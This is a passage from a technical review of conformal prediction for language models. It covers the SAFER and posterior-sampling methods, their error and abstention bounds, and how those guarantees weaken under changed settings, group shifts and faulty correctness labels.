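where a failure is a question that loses all its acceptable answers. The added 1 treats the new question as a failure, which is the worst case. With 99 questions and β = 0.1, the filter may fail on nine of them.

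Together, the two steps limit the failure rate to α + β − αβ. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the limit is 14.5%, and five open models had average failure rates between 12.5% and 13.8% on TriviaQA. With β = 0.1, filtering reduced the average set for Llama-3.1-8B from 7.9 answers to 5.5. The user still has to choose among several answers. SAFER also draws the same number of samples for easy and hard questions, whereas the method of Quach and colleagues can stop early.

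SAFER abstains if it can't meet α even with the maximum number of draws. This rule corrects a fault in an earlier method, TRON, which didn't account for questions the model never answers correctly. In one test with a target of 3%, TRON's failure rate was over 6%.

However, SAFER abstains on the whole task and can't pick out individual hard questions. Wang and colleagues also report an "abstention rate", which is the share of questions with no acceptable draw, or one minus pass@N. For Qwen2.5-7B on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, it falls from 37% with one draw to 22% with 19. A deployed system can't recognize the questions with no acceptable draw, because that would require knowing the answers.

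The combined guarantee is also somewhat weaker than the paper states. The proof combines the limits on the two steps as if each held for at least 95% of calibration sets, but the limit on the second step holds only on average over calibration sets. With β = 0.4, Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate on TriviaQA averaged 41.8% against a limit of 43%, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points between runs. Some runs therefore probably exceeded the limit, although part of the spread comes from chance differences between test sets.

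### Posterior sampling: calibrating what the model returns

A set of five answers is little use to someone who asked for a biography. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, return one answer or abstain. Their main comparison is with a method by Mohri and Hashimoto that deletes doubtful claims from a finished answer, which can remove steps that the rest of the answer needs. Posterior sampling accepts or rejects whole answers:

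1. A second model scores each claim between 0 and 1, assuming that the earlier claims are correct. The answer's score is the product, so claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.68.
2. The system resamples until an answer's score reaches a threshold τ. The accepted answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the model. This restricted distribution is the posterior.
3. On 10% of draws, the system draws an abstention instead of an answer. An abstention always passes, so the system has something to return even if no answer does.

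If a share *a* of the model's answers to a question pass the threshold, the chance of abstaining is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*a*). The chance is 10% if every answer passes, 18% if half do and 53% if one in ten does. Unlike SAFER, the system therefore abstains more often on questions where its answers score badly.

Each value of τ gives a different output distribution, and calibration selects one using 20 sampled answers per prompt. If ten of the 20 pass and two of those contain a false claim, the chance of returning a false answer is (0.9 × 2/20) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 10/20), or 16%. If a stricter threshold removes five of the correct answers but neither of the false ones, the chance rises to 28%. Because a stricter threshold can increase the error in this way, the method assigns each threshold the highest error found at that threshold or any stricter one. It averages these errors over the prompts, counting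 one extra prompt as a certain failure, and takes the lowest τ that meets the target.

Emmenegger and colleagues tested this on FActScore, a benchmark in which models write short biographies of 682 people and other entities. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the biographies, GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 checked them against Wikipedia. Without a threshold, about 40% of the biographies contained no false claims. Posterior sampling and the deletion method both met every target for the share of responses without a false claim.

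At strict targets, GPT-5.4 rated the biographies from posterior sampling as more complete and helpful than those from the deletion method. But the deletion method scored higher when the ratings included abstentions, because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut biography above none. The biographies that posterior sampling returned were also slightly less likely to be entirely true.

The advantage was clearer on MATH problems, where a solution with missing steps is often useless. At targets of 60% and above, the deletion method left many solutions incomplete. With posterior sampling, stricter targets increased the share of returned solutions that were complete and reached the right answer.

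### When the rejection budget runs out

The proof for posterior sampling applies when the system chooses one of 20 scored answers or abstains. If the system instead keeps drawing new answers, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of calibration answers per prompt grows. Such a system also has to stop at some point, so Emmenegger and colleagues tested a cap of 50 draws.

If 10% of draws are abstentions, the chance of 50 draws without one is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so the system rarely reaches the limit. If only 1% are abstentions, the chance is 61%, so the system will often run out of draws when no answer passes.

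The experiment compared two ways of handling questions that run out of draws. In the worst case, where every such question gets a false answer, the error rate exceeded strict targets when the share of abstentions was very small, but not when it was 10% or 20%. When the system abstained on these questions instead, the error rate met the target at every share tested. Abstaining is therefore the better choice when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

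### What a poor score costs

These proofs hold regardless of how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, but a poor score makes the sets larger or the abstentions more frequent. Replacing GPT-4o's ratings with its token probabilities made little difference to posterior sampling on FActScore, and the error rate still met the target.

In SAFER's test with GPT-4o-mini, filtering achieved very little. The filter scored each answer by the share of samples that agreed with it. With β from 0.05 to 0.2, the failure rate after filtering was 22.9%, the same as before. The filter was allowed to remove every acceptable answer for up to a fifth of the questions that had one, but it did so for none, so it probably removed few answers of any kind.

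A bound can hold even when most of the returned answers are wrong, because posterior sampling counts an abstention as error-free. Suppose the scores are random, 40% of the model's answers are correct, and the target error rate is 10%. Random scores can't improve the accuracy of the accepted answers, so the system can meet the target only by abstaining on about 83% of questions. It answers the other 17% and gets 60% of those wrong, which is 10% of all questions.

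Ensuring that most returned answers are right requires a bound on selective accuracy, the share of returned answers that are correct. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which computes the Clopper–Pearson bound using only the calibration answers that pass a threshold, then picks the most lenient threshold whose bound meets the target. If the scores were random and the model were 40% accurate, almost no threshold would qualify, and the system would abstain on everything. The method also needs enough accepted calibration answers. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10% takes at least 29, even if all of them are correct.

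### Changed questions and changed settings

The bound can fail when new questions differ from the calibration questions. Quach and colleagues explicitly exclude conversations, where each prompt depends on the previous one. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that standard conformal sets on MMLU contained the right option less often than the target rate when the calibration and test questions came from different subjects. Their method gives more weight to calibration questions similar to the new prompt, so it can help only if the calibration set contains some.

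Harder versions of the same task can also cause problems. Kaur and colleagues applied the method of Quach and colleagues to puzzles about the relative positions of objects, and found that more varied calibration sets did not improve its performance on puzzles that needed many more reasoning steps.

The guarantee can fail even if the questions and the model's training stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the quantization (the numerical precision at which the model runs), testing eight small models with 12 combinations of these settings. On MMLU-Pro, the sets were supposed to contain the right option 90% of the time. When the models ran at temperature 0.5 with 4-bit weights, the sets contained it 90.2% of the time with thresholds calibrated at those settings. With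 thresholds from other settings, the figure fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

Suppose, for example, that at temperature 2 the model gives the right option a probability of 20% and a wrong one 80%. A threshold of 10% keeps both. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds against the right option to the fourth power, from 4:1 to 256:1. The right option's probability falls to 0.4%, so the same threshold removes it.

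The effect varied between models and datasets, and in some cases the sets contained the right option more often than guaranteed, so a team can't apply a standard correction. It can recalibrate whenever the settings change, or it can calibrate under all the settings it might use and keep the most lenient threshold, which makes the sets larger. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested only questions with a fixed list of options, but thresholds on the probability of free text would probably have a similar problem, since those probabilities also depend on temperature.

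### Good on average, bad for a group

A bound on the average error rate allows some groups of questions to have much higher error rates. Suppose 80% of the answered questions are easy, with an error rate of 5%, and 20% are hard, with an error rate of 25%. The average is 9%, which meets a 10% target. If hard questions later make up half of the answered questions, the average rises to 15%.

Salem and colleagues measured this with three small models on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of groups changed moderately, the standard threshold broke the 10% limit for at least one group in up to 47% of trials.

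Their alternative sets a separate threshold for each group and subgroup, such as hard questions within one subject. With Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, it had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the models either abstained on everything or, in Llama's case, still slightly exceeded the limit for some group. Each group also needs its own calibration questions, so the method can't protect small groups.

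Making the groups ever smaller doesn't lead to a guarantee for each question. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for every individual prompt is impossible with finite data without further assumptions. A calibration set normally contains no copies of the new prompt, so it provides no direct evidence of the failure rate on that prompt. The paper instead uses a threshold that varies with features of the prompt, which gives a guarantee relative to those features.

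### Faulty correctness labels

Every bound in this section limits the rate of answers that the calibration labelers would mark wrong. Random labeling mistakes mostly make the system too cautious. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong and the labelers flip one label in ten at random, the apparent error rate is 14%, so calibration produces a stricter threshold.

Two experiments confirm this. *SCOPE* (2026) calibrates language models that judge which of two responses is better. The error rate stayed below the 10% target with up to 20% of the labels flipped, but at 20% many judges abstained on nearly everything. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims about images, flipping up to 15% of the labels raised abstention from 25% to 77%, but the bound still held.

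Labels that consistently accept wrong answers are more dangerous. If they miss a third of the errors, a measured error rate of 10% means a true rate of 15%, and a larger calibration set won't reveal the difference. In one of the X-ray examples from Quach and colleagues, the only report counted as acceptable described scarring at the top of the right lung, but the radiologist had found it at the top of both lungs and the base of the left. The report passed because the 14 medical labels don't distinguish left from right.

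The tsunami example shows that a label can also depend too much on wording. The summary labeled acceptable says that part of a boat found off Oregon is suspected to be from the tsunami and that biologists consider the environmental threat small. One of the seven summaries labeled unacceptable says almost the same thing in slightly different words, but its ROUGE-L score fell below the cutoff.

In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, the model translated each puzzle into a logic program, and a program counted as acceptable if the software could parse it. The guarantee therefore covers only syntax, and a program that parses can still give the wrong answer.

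Quach and colleagues prove that the bound still holds if the labels are too strict, meaning they sometimes reject a good answer but never accept a bad one. A team that can't get perfect labels should therefore choose strict ones, such as an exact match with a reference answer, even though they lead to larger sets or more abstentions.
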